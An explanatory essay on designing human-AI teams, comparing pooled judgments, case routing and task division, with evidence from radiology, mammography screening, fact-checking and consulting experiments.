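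A similar approach puts the experts' judgment into the algorithm. In *Effective Generative AI*, Saghafian and Idan (2024) describe work with the Mayo Clinic on reducing hospital readmissions after transplants. A model that included experts' intuition as an input did better than the best algorithm without it, which in turn did much better than the best expert. They call the combined model a centaur, which is another meaning of the word. Like the readers of case files in Meehl's book, the experts had useful information but were poor at turning it into a prediction.

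### Why averaging differs from discussion

Pooling doesn't require anyone to know when the AI is wrong. The formula gives both answers some weight in every case and relies on their errors to cancel out. Berger and colleagues are cautious about synergy when people take advice, but they say synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent judgments statistically.

How well the errors cancel depends on how closely they are related. For numerical estimates by two equally accurate judges with no consistent bias:

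error of the average = error of one judge × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

Here, "error" means the standard deviation of a judge's errors, and ρ is the correlation between the two judges' errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and averaging the two estimates reduces the error by 29%. If ρ is 0.9, averaging reduces it by only 2.5%. A doctor who reads the AI's estimate before making their own will tend to move toward it, which raises ρ. The doctor's estimate may become more accurate, but it also becomes less useful as a second opinion. In Everett's trial, the AI's answers likewise moved toward the doctor's when it received the doctor's answer first.

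Discussion lets team members share reasons, which averaging their answers does not. Suppose the AI recommends increasing a patient's dose because the medicine appears not to be working, but the doctor knows the patient has stopped taking it. Averaging their recommendations would produce a smaller increase in the dose of a medicine the patient isn't taking. If the doctor told the AI what she knew, it should withdraw its advice. Discussion is useful when one member knows a fact that should settle the case, and risky when members share only how confident they are. A team can get some of the benefits of both independent judgment and discussion by having each member record an answer first, then discussing only the cases where the answers differ.

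Averaging also needs sensible weights when one member is much better. If the errors are independent, the best weight for each judge is proportional to 1 divided by the square of that judge's error:

| Person's error compared with the AI's | Best weight for the person | Reduction in the AI's error |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 50% | 29% |
| Twice as large | 20% | 11% |
| Five times as large | 4% | 2% |

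If a person's errors are twice as large as the AI's, averaging the two judgments equally would give a result about 12% worse than the AI alone, while giving the person's judgment a weight of 20% would give a better one. People choosing between their own forecasts and the model's in the airline experiment faced roughly this gap. They might have done better than either option by moving the model's forecast a fifth of the way toward their own.

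The last row shows why pooling may not justify its cost for long. A doctor has to assess every case in full to contribute, however small their weight, so if the accuracy gap widens that far, a hospital would be paying for a complete second assessment of each patient to remove about 2% of the AI's error. epocrates, a medical reference service, reports on four authors who think AI alone may soon provide better care than doctor-controlled teams at five basic cognitive tasks in medicine. Two of the four have commercial interests in autonomous care, and the group's forecast goes well beyond diagnosing written cases.

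## When cases or tasks are divided between them

Combining a person's judgment with an AI's takes the person's time on every case. A side-by-side team avoids that by dividing either the cases or the steps of a job. Steps depend on one another, so a consultant who writes a recommendation based on an AI's data analysis needs that analysis to be right. Researchers have tested dividing cases in careful experiments, but the evidence on dividing steps is much weaker.

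### Radiologists and an AI with the same X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. In some conditions, the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's estimated probability of each abnormality, or both. They all worked both with and without the AI, and 68 read the same scans both ways, so the researchers could see how the AI changed individual judgments.

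The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model trained on about 224,000 X-rays that did not use clinical histories. Most of the conditions it looks for have no definitive test, so the researchers scored everyone against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. "Accurate" in this experiment means agreeing with that panel.

By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with an abnormality and one without, it assigned the higher probability to the patient with the abnormality 85% of the time. Ideally combining a radiologist's opinion with the AI's would have raised this to 88%.

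When the radiologists could see the AI's estimates, the gap between their own estimates and the AI's shrank by about 18%, but their average accuracy did not improve and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history did reduce their average error, by 4%, which shows that they had useful information the AI lacked.

Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and less accurate when the AI was unsure, so their average accuracy stayed about the same.

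### How the radiologists misused the AI's estimates

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own, although both had looked at the same X-ray. The formula that best fits their answers is:

final log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × AI's evidence

The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The AI's evidence is the log-odds of its estimate minus the log-odds of the abnormality's usual rate. A perfect reasoner would give both terms a weight of 1, but would count only the evidence that the AI added to their own reading.

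Suppose 20% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist puts one patient's chance at 30%, and the AI puts it at 40%. The formula gives:

0.88 × ln(0.30 / 0.70) + 0.26 × [ln(0.40 / 0.60) − ln(0.20 / 0.80)] ≈ −0.49

That is a probability of 38%. But if the AI's estimate is based on the same faint shadow the radiologist had already noticed, it adds no new information, and the radiologist should have stayed at 30%.

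Giving the AI too little weight does no harm by itself, because a radiologist who moves a quarter of the way toward the right answer is still closer to it than before. Double counting is more dangerous because it can move the radiologist in the wrong direction. The researchers estimate that in 22.5% of readings, the AI's estimate seemed to point one way but, given what the radiologist already knew, really pointed the other.

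### Why the researchers favored dividing the scans

The researchers next calculated who should read each scan, given the AI's estimate. They priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and the AI's at nothing, and tried a range of costs for a missed diagnosis. Their main example was airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs.

Joint reading was rarely the best choice. The AI's estimate helped the radiologists when it was confident that the lungs were clear, but the AI did even better alone. When the AI was unsure, the radiologists did better without its estimate. The AI should have read almost all the scans if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, while radiologists should have read about half, mostly without the AI, if it cost a great deal. The most accurate division would have produced fewer costly errors than having a radiologist read every scan alone, and saved about $4.90 of the $10 per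 scan.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mainly work "next to as opposed to with AI". This conclusion depends on the two mistakes radiologists make when combining the evidence. If they had combined it perfectly, joint reading would have been the best choice for most scans once a missed diagnosis was expensive enough. At a cost of $10,000 per missed diagnosis, the AI would have read only 21% of scans by itself. So the case for dividing these scans is strong only as long as radiologists can't be taught to use the AI properly.

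About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, but neither their experience nor their unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would.

Nobody tried this division; the researchers calculated its results from readings that the radiologists had made under other arrangements. A radiologist who knew that the AI had removed the easy scans might expect more disease in the rest and read them differently. The researchers also caution that their conclusion may not hold for generative AI, which can do more than supply a probability.

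Practice may also change how radiologists use an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first and 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust the AI, or they may have stopped checking it so carefully. We can't tell which from the rejection rate, because it measures how often they agreed with the AI, not whether they were right. Patient mortality didn't change, but that is a crude measure of how well the radiologists read the scans.

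### A method for choosing who decides

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a simpler way to decide whether to leave a case to the AI, leave it to a person, or have the AI assist the person. They then tested their choices on new participants, which the radiology study had not done.

The method works most simply for yes-or-no questions. It needs a calibrated AI, meaning that 70% of the statements it rates as 70% likely to be true really are true. It also needs one measurement of people: V(x), the share of cases they get right when they see an AI estimate of x. An AI deciding alone picks the likelier answer, so its chance of being right is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The best accuracy available for that case is:

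best accuracy = max{V(x), x, 1 − x}

If V(x) is the largest of the three, a person should decide. Otherwise the AI should.

In July 2024 the researchers measured V(x) by paying 1,501 people online to judge 30 short factual statements each. GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, supplied the estimates without searching the internet. The participants could look things up. At three levels of AI confidence, the figures were roughly:

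| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI alone right | Person who sees the estimate right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

A person did better than the AI on estimates between 33% and 69%. Outside that range, people would have done better by copying it.

The same measurements also help decide whether the person should see the AI's estimate. Suppose the AI's estimate is 24% for half the statements and 81% for the other half. People who see these estimates get an average of 76% right, but they would get little more than 62% right if they were told only the average estimate, about 52%. Exact estimates are therefore valuable over the whole range. But V(x) barely changes between 33% and 69%, so seeing the estimate should make almost no difference on the statements that people ought to judge.

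In September 2024, new participants tested these predictions. Each judged eight statements under each of five arrangements, in random order. In the divided arrangements, they judged only the statements that the rule assigned to people, and the researchers calculated the AI's share of the score from its estimates:

| Arrangement | Right | Synergy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 68.9% | | 48 seconds |
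| AI alone | 73.3% | | 0 |
| Person sees the AI's exact estimate on every statement | 72.3% | −1.0 | 45 seconds |
| Person sees one of three broad estimates on every statement | 72.5% | −0.8 | 45 seconds |
| Divided, person doesn't see the AI's estimate for each statement | 74.7% | +1.4 | 16 seconds |
| Divided, person sees the AI's estimate | 74.9% | +1.6 | 20 seconds |

The times in the divided arrangements are averages that include the statements the AI decided alone.

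This is unusually direct evidence for side-by-side work. People from the same pool, with the same AI, produced synergy when they divided the statements with it and a loss when they judged all of them with its help. The divided arrangement also took less than half the time. Adding the AI's estimate to the statements that people judged gained only 0.2 of a point, which could easily be chance.

Participants saw the correct answer after every statement, so a lack of feedback can't fully explain the poor joint results, but forty statements may have been too few for them to learn where the AI tended to fail. They also put in less effort when the AI seemed sure. In the first stage, they spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure, though the reduced effort seems to have harmed their judgment only modestly.

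Unlike the radiologists, the fact-checkers gave the AI roughly the right weight, and their main mistake was overconfidence in their own judgment. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but be more open to advice. Dividing the cases reduced the effect of these mistakes in both experiments.

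The researchers also tested a formula that combined the human and AI judgments on every statement, as in the studies of pooled diagnoses. It was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 74.9% when the statements were divided between people and the AI, and it would need a person to judge every statement. The small gain hardly justified the extra work here, although doctors who bring different knowledge to a diagnosis may add more than amateurs checking facts.

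### Where the method can go wrong

The method assumes that an AI estimate of 50% affects people's accuracy in the same way however the AI arrived at it. People would then do equally well whether every statement in the group is a toss-up or half are almost certainly true and half almost certainly false. This assumption can't be exactly right if the statements that are easy for the AI are also easy for people.

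In the test, people without the AI's estimates were right 1.6 percentage points more often than predicted from the first stage, which is a small error of this kind. The other predictions from that stage were at least as close, so the assumption seems good enough for short factual claims. The assumption would be riskier in a field where people and the AI find the same cases difficult.

The benefit of dividing the work also shrinks as the AI improves. In an August 2026 revision, the researchers estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model with access to web search, replaced GPT-4o:

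| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Person sees the AI's estimate on every statement | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that people decide | 45.5% | 13.9% |

These are forecasts for a sample of 5,000 statements, based on how people had responded to GPT-4o, not results from a new experiment. Most of the statements left for people would be near the edge of the range where a person helps, so the division would beat the AI alone by only 0.4 points before rounding. An employer might not consider that gain worth paying people to judge a seventh of the statements.

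Having people judge every statement with Sol's help would now lower accuracy by more than three points. As the AI improves, joint judgment loses more accuracy relative to automation, whereas a good routing rule sends people fewer cases. Some of Sol's apparent errors also come from the data. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's disagreements with the official answers and found that 12 involved official answers that were wrong or ambiguous.

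### The Swedish mammography trial

A hospital can also use an AI to decide how many radiologists should read a scan. MASAI, a trial in Sweden's breast screening program, randomly assigned 105,934 women to this system or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

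Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These are cancers that the screening missed or that were not yet visible at the time.

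| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial tested whether the AI system was acceptably close to the standard one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the system narrowly passed. The observed 12% reduction in interval cancers could be due to chance (p = 0.41).

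The rise in detection is better established (p = 0.031). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group screened without it. Together with the detection rates, these counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with the AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, while only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. The next screening would presumably have caught some of the extra cancers, and others might never have caused harm. The trial therefore shows that the system finds more cancers, but it doesn't show how many women benefit.

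Lund University says the amount of reading fell by 44%. If 100 mammograms normally require 200 readings, a 44% reduction leaves 112. The rule would produce that number if 12 of the 100 mammograms got a second reader.

MASAI is a mixed form because the AI both divided the work and took part in it. Its scores determined how much human attention each mammogram got, as in routing. But a radiologist read every mammogram and could use the AI's marks as a second opinion, as in an integrated team.

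The trial can't separate these two contributions. The reduction in reading must come largely from using one radiologist instead of two, but the extra cancers could be due to the marks, to the radiologists' knowledge of the score, or to both. Separating these effects would require more groups, such as one in which the AI chose the number of readers but showed them no marks or scores. MASAI also had no group with one unaided radiologist or with the AI alone, so it doesn't measure synergy. It compares one working system with another, which is the comparison people running a screening program need when deciding whether to change it.

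### The consultants and the limits of GPT-4

The steps in a business project vary more than mammogram readings do, so dividing a project sensibly requires knowing which steps the AI does well. Dell'Acqua and colleagues' experiment with 758 consultants showed in 2023 how much this knowledge matters.

The researchers had 385 consultants develop ideas for new products, which was within GPT-4's abilities, and 373 work on a business problem selected because it was beyond them, according to Empirical Economics of AI, a catalog of research. Consultants with GPT-4 generally did better on the product work, and those who had started out weakest improved most. On the business problem, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without AI, according to a passage from the paper in NAB Amplify, a media-industry publication.

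GPT-4 is long out of date, so its failure on this problem is weak evidence of which steps a company should keep for its staff in 2026. The more lasting result is that access to the same AI made professionals better at one task and worse at another. Dividing tasks between people and AI works only if the division separates the tasks AI helps with from those it makes worse.

The researchers didn't tell the consultants how to share the work with GPT-4, so the consultants chose for themselves.

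### Three ways of working with the same AI

Candelon and colleagues later analyzed those choices, studying 244 consultants as they used GPT-4 on a business problem in a total of nearly 5,000 exchanges. According to Walsh in *3 ways to use AI*, the consultants used interview notes and business data to recommend which of three brands a fictional company should invest in, and wrote a memo to its chief executive. The researchers scored whether the recommendation was correct and how persuasive the memo was.

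| How the consultant worked | Share of consultants | Accuracy | Persuasiveness | Skill gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the AI throughout ("cyborg") | 60% | Lower than centaurs | About the same as centaurs | Working with AI |
| Kept control and used the AI for narrow help ("centaur") | 14% | Highest | About the same as cyborgs | Knowledge of the field |
| Handed over everything ("self-automator") | 27% | Lower than centaurs | Lowest | Neither |

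The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The researchers' summary ranks the groups by accuracy but gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how large the centaurs' lead was. There were also only about 34 centaurs. If 70% of them were right, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

The integrated style had an unexpected weakness. Some cyborgs followed the usual advice and asked GPT-4 to check its own work, but it gave such confident explanations for its wrong answers that they believed it. A consultant who calculated the growth rates in Excel had a result that didn't depend on GPT-4's explanation.

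Among the self-automators, 44% changed nothing in the AI's output and the rest made only superficial edits, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. This may understate how common the habit is. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that the consultants were unusually diligent and knew that researchers were watching them.

The consultants chose their own styles, so the ranking doesn't show that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. Suppose strong analysts are right 80% of the time and weaker ones 60%, whichever style they use. If three-quarters of the centaurs are strong analysts but only half of the cyborgs are, the centaurs will be right 75% of the time and the cyborgs 70%. That five-point gap would come entirely from who chose each style, so a company wouldn't gain accuracy by telling its cyborgs to work like centaurs.

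The centaurs' lead may also depend on the task. GPT-4 was bad at the kind of business problem used in the 2023 experiment, where people did better without it. If this task was similar, the consultants who used GPT-4 least would probably do best. The centaurs may then have led because this job was best done mostly by people. Their lead wouldn't be evidence for giving the AI a substantial share of the steps, because they didn't do that. On a task that suits the AI, the order might be reversed.

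Candelon and colleagues advise companies to encourage centaur behavior when accuracy matters most and cyborg behavior for creative work. That's reasonable to try, but the study is better evidence of how differently people use the same AI than of which way they should use it.

### Agents that do whole steps

Since 2025, AI agents have let people divide the steps of a project more fully between themselves and AI. An agent can carry out a series of actions by itself, so a person can hand it a whole stage instead of asking it questions.

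e-Discovery Team's *The New Stanford–Carnegie Study*, a blog post, describes a comparison of people, agents and mixed workflows. People did higher-quality work, and agents were much faster. Adding AI to a person's existing way of working improved efficiency by 24.3%. Dividing the work according to what each did best improved it by 68.7% and kept the results accurate.

The post's headline gives 68.7% as the mixed teams' lead over agents working alone. That seems inconsistent with the finding that agents were far faster than people, so the comparison is more likely with people working alone. The figure could mean either 68.7% less time, which would cut an hour's job to about 19 minutes, or 68.7% more work per hour, which would cut it to about 36.

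The result fits the case for dividing work by ability but doesn't compare that approach with close collaboration. People who add AI to an existing routine aren't necessarily working with it as an integrated team. They may have asked it for help with just a few steps. The percentages also measure only efficiency, so the nearly threefold difference doesn't show that dividing the work improves quality.

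At a 2026 conference, Sinan Aral of MIT presented findings that people became more productive, creative and effective when their agents suited their personalities than when they used standard language models. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *2026 Annual Conference Report* (2026) describes the gains as "outsized" but gives no figures. If the findings hold up, an experiment comparing integrated and side-by-side teams will have to use the same agent in both, because a well-matched agent could make either form look better.

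The same report describes work by Frank Nagle showing that software developers who got AI coding tools spent more of their time writing code and much less on collaborative work such as reviewing other people's code. Dekker and Woods warned about this kind of change. A developer may finish more code while the team does less checking, and measuring only that developer's output would miss the drop in checking.

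### The comparison that office studies lack

The fact-checking experiment randomly varied whether people saw the AI's estimate on every statement or divided the statements with it. None of these office studies randomly varied whether people used AI on every step of a job or divided the steps with it. They compared people with and without AI, looked at working styles people had chosen, or compared one kind of AI help with another.

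In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2025) came closer than most to testing whether a person and a language model should take separate parts of a task. They randomly assigned 486 people to different ways of creating something with a model. In some, the person led and the model offered suggestions or asked questions, and in another the model led. This isolates the effect of who leads, but the person and the model work on the same piece together in both forms, so the study doesn't test dividing the work.

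A fair trial could follow the design that *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* suggests for software developers, but with the person and the AI each doing fixed steps instead of taking turns. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% correct, it would need about 350 people in each of the two groups that worked with the AI, more than the total number of consultants in the study of cyborgs and centaurs.

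## How to design each kind of team

An employer who can't wait for such a trial can start by examining the job. Dividing it between people and AI makes sense only if its parts can be separated without much extra work, which isn't possible in some jobs.

### Whether the work comes apart

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) treats a job as a bundle of tasks. An employer can split a weak bundle by giving one task to an AI and leaving the rest to a person. The employer can't reassign the tasks in a strong bundle separately, so the AI improves the work but the person keeps the whole job.

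Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* describes three things that make a bundle strong:

- *Unpredictable demand.* A routine call to customer service can turn into a delicate one. A leading customer service firm in Hangzhou had used a specialized AI for two years and still needed people to recognize what customers weren't saying outright. A senior manager said that splitting off this work would mean "frequent switches between the AI and human modes", which would cost too much.
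- *Spillovers.* Doing one task can make a person better at another. A radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image.
- *Shared output.* When several contributors produce one result, it is hard to tell who caused a mistake.

Booking flights was a weak part of a travel agent's job, and once customers could do it online, agents lost it.

Spillovers matter less when little information is lost in a handover. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, shows that an AI can change which tasks belong in one job by reducing that loss, even if it automates nothing. For example, if an AI wrote a good summary of the radiologist's conversation with the patient, a colleague who had never met the patient might read the scan almost as well.

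### What handovers cost

Suppose a job has ten six-minute steps, and an AI takes over five of them, saving the person 30 minutes. Each time work goes to the AI and comes back, the person spends five minutes briefing it and checking its work. If the AI's steps alternate with the person's, the five handovers take 25 minutes, so the person saves only 5 minutes overall. If the AI's steps are consecutive, one handover is enough and the person saves 25 minutes.

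This assumes that checking a block of five steps takes no longer than checking one. That is reasonable when the final result exposes any earlier mistake, as when a set of accounts fails to balance. It is less reasonable for a research memo, where the checker may have to go through every source. If part of the cost is the same for every block and part grows with the number of steps, then:

net saving = 30 − (number of blocks × cost per block) − (5 × checking cost per step)

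| Cost per block | Checking cost per step | Saving, five scattered steps | Saving, one block of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0 minutes | 5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 3 minutes | 5 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 0 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

Grouping steps into a block loses its advantage only when all of the checking time grows with the number of steps. A block could even do worse than scattered steps if tracing a mistake back through five steps took longer than checking each step as it finished.

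Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, build a formal model around the same idea. The AI works through a block of steps, and a person checks only the last one. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again, so:

expected human time for a block = time for one check / probability that the AI gets every step right

In one of their examples, a job has two steps that suit the AI and two that don't. If we read their units as minutes, each suitable step takes a person 8 minutes. The AI gets it right 70% of the time, and a check takes 6 minutes. Giving the AI one such step alone takes an average of 6 / 0.7 ≈ 8.6 minutes of human time, so it's faster for the person to do it. But if the two suitable steps are next to each other, the AI can do both before a single check, which takes an average of 6 / 0.49 ≈ 12.2 minutes of human time instead of 16. Whether using AI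 saves time on this job therefore depends on the order of the steps.

Demirer and colleagues used records of business processes to compare workflows with the same share of steps that AI could do. Workflows where those steps were scattered used AI for fewer of them. This is a correlation, but it fits the model.

In the model, giving the AI a step that a person does better can save human time, because keeping that step would break up a block of AI steps. In a three-step example, a person is faster than the AI at the first two steps, taking 25 and 6 minutes. If the AI does only the last step, the job takes 35.4 minutes of human time. If the AI does all three, it succeeds only about once in four attempts, mainly because it usually fails at the middle step. But each attempt needs only one four-minute check, so the job takes an average of 15.6 minutes of human time.

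That saving depends on the person catching every failure. If the person missed one faulty result in ten, about 22% of the jobs that passed the check would contain a mistake, compared with about 1% if the person did the first two steps correctly and the AI did only the last. One miss in ten is not a pessimistic guess, given the doctors who followed errors planted in an AI's advice. Long AI blocks therefore suit work with a reliable test at the end.

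### When one weak step spoils the job

Some work has value only if every step goes well. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this in 1993 as O-ring production, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In such work the qualities of the steps multiply instead of adding up. Suppose nine steps of a job each go right 99% of the time and the tenth goes right 60% of the time:

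chance that the whole job is right = 0.99⁹ × 0.60 ≈ 55%

Perfecting the nine good steps would raise the overall success rate to 60%. Improving the weak step to 80% would raise it to 73%, so the person should spend their time on the weak step.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes some of the tasks, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the algebra. If a worker has h hours for n tasks and produces quality a per hour, and a machine does k of the tasks at quality θ, then:

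output before = (a × h / n)ⁿ

output after = θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If a machine takes over five of a worker's ten tasks, the worker has twice as long for each of the other five, so the quality of that work doubles. Output then rises as long as the machine's quality is more than half the worker's original quality.

This is too generous for many jobs, because it assumes that twice the time always produces twice the quality. A step that already goes right 95% of the time can't become twice as reliable. Suppose all ten steps start at 95%, which gives the whole job a 60% chance of being right. If the extra time raises the person's five steps to 99%, the AI has to get each of the other five right at least 91% of the time, or the whole job becomes less likely to be right. The focus mechanism still helps, but in this example it can only make up for an AI about four points below the person's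 original 95%, rather than one half as good as the person.

The benefit also disappears if the employer fills the freed time with more jobs. A manager can use the 30 minutes to improve the remaining steps or to increase output, but can't use the same minutes for both.

Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so an employer should compare whole arrangements rather than individual tasks. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans adds that firms may therefore adopt several tools at once. This doesn't apply to routing separate cases, because a mistake on one scan doesn't affect the next.

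### Designing an integrated team

In an integrated team the person stays involved throughout, so the design problem is how the person and the AI keep track of each other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, developed a method for this with robots in mind. They argue that assigning tasks isn't enough to determine how a team works, because the members depend on one another during the work. This dependence is "hard" when one member can't do the task without the other, and "soft" when a member could manage alone but does better with help, such as a warning to watch a step. In their experience, handling soft dependence well often separates great teams from good ones.

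They set three requirements, which apply to the person as well as the machine:

- *Observability.* Each member can see what matters about the other's progress and knowledge.
- *Predictability.* Each acts consistently enough for the other to plan around it.
- *Directability.* Each can influence what the other does, through an order, a suggestion or a timely fact.

More is not always better, since too much information can also be a problem. To find out how much is enough, the designer lists every step of the job, who could do it and how the other member could help. For a chest scan, part of the list might look like this:

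| Step | Can the AI do it? | What the radiologist can add | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure a nodule | Yes, reliably | Nothing useful | Nothing further |
| Find faint nodules | Yes, but it misses some | A second look at doubtful areas | The AI marks where it is unsure |
| Allow for a medicine the patient has stopped taking | Only if someone tells it | The missing fact | A way to tell the AI during the case |

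The designer then makes a second list, in which the radiologist does each step and the AI helps. The last row shows what many advice systems lack, which is a way to discuss disagreements. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) criticizes the fact that a radiologist who disagreed with CheXpert could only pick one answer or the other. With a system built for discussion, the two might have reached a third diagnosis that neither had considered.

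Johnson and colleagues demonstrated the method in a virtual robotics contest with 26 teams. This shows that engineers can use the method, but not how much it improves performance, because an entry's performance also depends on its builders' skill and software.

*Predictable behavior.* The chess engines trained for weaker partners were worse players than Leela but better teammates. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, make a similar case for AI advice. In their model, the user either accepts the AI's answer or ignores it and solves the case alone. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. Solving the case costs half a point of effort, and the user always gets it right. It therefore pays to accept any answer that is at least 75% likely to be right. Here is how two AIs might compare on 100 cases:

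| | Cases where the AI is confident | Cases where it is unsure | AI's accuracy | Team's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 40, all right | 60, 44 right | 84% | 40 + 30 = 70 |
| Second AI | 60, 59 right | 40, 20 right | 79% | 58 + 20 = 78 |

The second AI is less accurate but makes the better teammate, because the user can rely on it in more cases. Its extra mistakes do no harm, since they occur in cases the user solves anyway.

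Bansal and colleagues trained AIs to maximize the team's expected score instead of their own accuracy. No people took part; the researchers calculated what an ideal user would do. The method worked on an artificial data set designed to illustrate the problem. On four real data sets, covering credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the expected score usually rose, but the score from the actual outcomes fell every time. For hospital deaths, that score fell from 0.80 to 0.765 points per case with the simpler of two models.

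The two scores can differ partly because an AI can raise the expected score by becoming more confident in answers it already gets right, which adds no right answers. On one of the credit data sets and on the reoffending data, teams with the retrained AIs scored exactly what the user would have scored alone, apparently because the AIs had become too unsure to be useful. The argument that accuracy isn't everything is sound, but these results don't provide a dependable way to train a better teammate.

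Updating an AI can also make a good team worse. Suppose an AI reads 100 scans and makes all 15 of its errors on the 30 blurred ones. A doctor learns this and reads the blurred scans herself. She gets 24 of them right, so the team gets 94 right overall. A new version of the AI makes only ten errors, but six are on sharp scans. If the doctor still reads only the blurred scans, the team's score falls to 88, even though the AI's own score has risen from 85 to 90. Developers can train an update to avoid new errors on cases the old version got right. If they don't, users need to know which kinds of errors have changed.

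*Visible uncertainty.* The AI should show how confident it is and why. The radiologists who worked with CheXpert counted the same evidence twice because they couldn't tell whether the AI's estimate used anything new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests separating new information from what the person already has. The AI could show whether its estimate is based on the shadow the radiologist has already marked or on an earlier scan the radiologist hasn't opened.

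*Timing.* Bainbridge argued that if a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a pace the person can follow, even if that is less efficient. Bainbridge also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse. The operators still made every decision themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work. An independent second opinion requires that extra work, so a team should use one only where independence matters. Doctors in the collaborative GPT-4 trial scored about the same whether the advice came before or after their own assessment, so the quicker order is a sensible default for routine cases.

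Bainbridge thought that people learn how a process behaves only by working with it and seeing the results, and that they forget classroom teaching that comes without exercises. People probably learn an AI's weaknesses the same way. Where feedback on real cases takes months, as in radiology, a hospital can build a practice set from old scans with known outcomes, including many that the AI gets wrong. Staff should repeat the exercise after every major update to the AI.

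### Designing a side-by-side team

A side-by-side team needs less conversation but more decisions in advance, beginning with which cases go to whom.

*Routing thresholds.* The model used by Bansal and colleagues also works as a routing rule, and it takes account of the cost of a person's time and of mistakes. Let a be the person's accuracy, λ the cost of their time and β the penalty for a wrong answer, with a right answer worth 1. The AI should keep a case when:

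AI's chance of being right ≥ a − λ / (1 + β)

If the person is right 90% of the time, and the penalty is 0.2 for using their time and 1 for a mistake, the threshold is 80%. If the penalty for a mistake is 9, the threshold rises to 88%. The more serious the errors, the less it matters that using the AI saves the person's time. As with any routing rule, a should be the person's accuracy on cases near the threshold, not on all cases.

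*Clear task boundaries.* People should divide a job where they have little to explain to whoever takes over. Demirer and colleagues call these places "natural seams", such as a finished design or a signed-off specification. Anyone who takes over in the middle of a step has to work out what the other was doing and why. Professors wipe their own boards for this reason, since finding and instructing a lower-paid worker in the middle of a lecture would cost more than it saved.

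*Augment Engineering* (2026) recommends a quality check wherever work passes from one AI tool to another, because an unnoticed mistake carries into later work. Checking every handoff would use up much of the time that long AI blocks save. A reasonable compromise is to check where a mistake would be serious and hard to notice later.

The choice of which steps to automate can also affect the people on the team. In the experiment in *Behavioral Externalities of Process Automation*, automating part of a project led to more and faster completions, but people who worked with robots took longer on their own tasks. Automating earlier steps helped more than automating later ones. Estimates of time saved should therefore come from a trial of the whole workflow.

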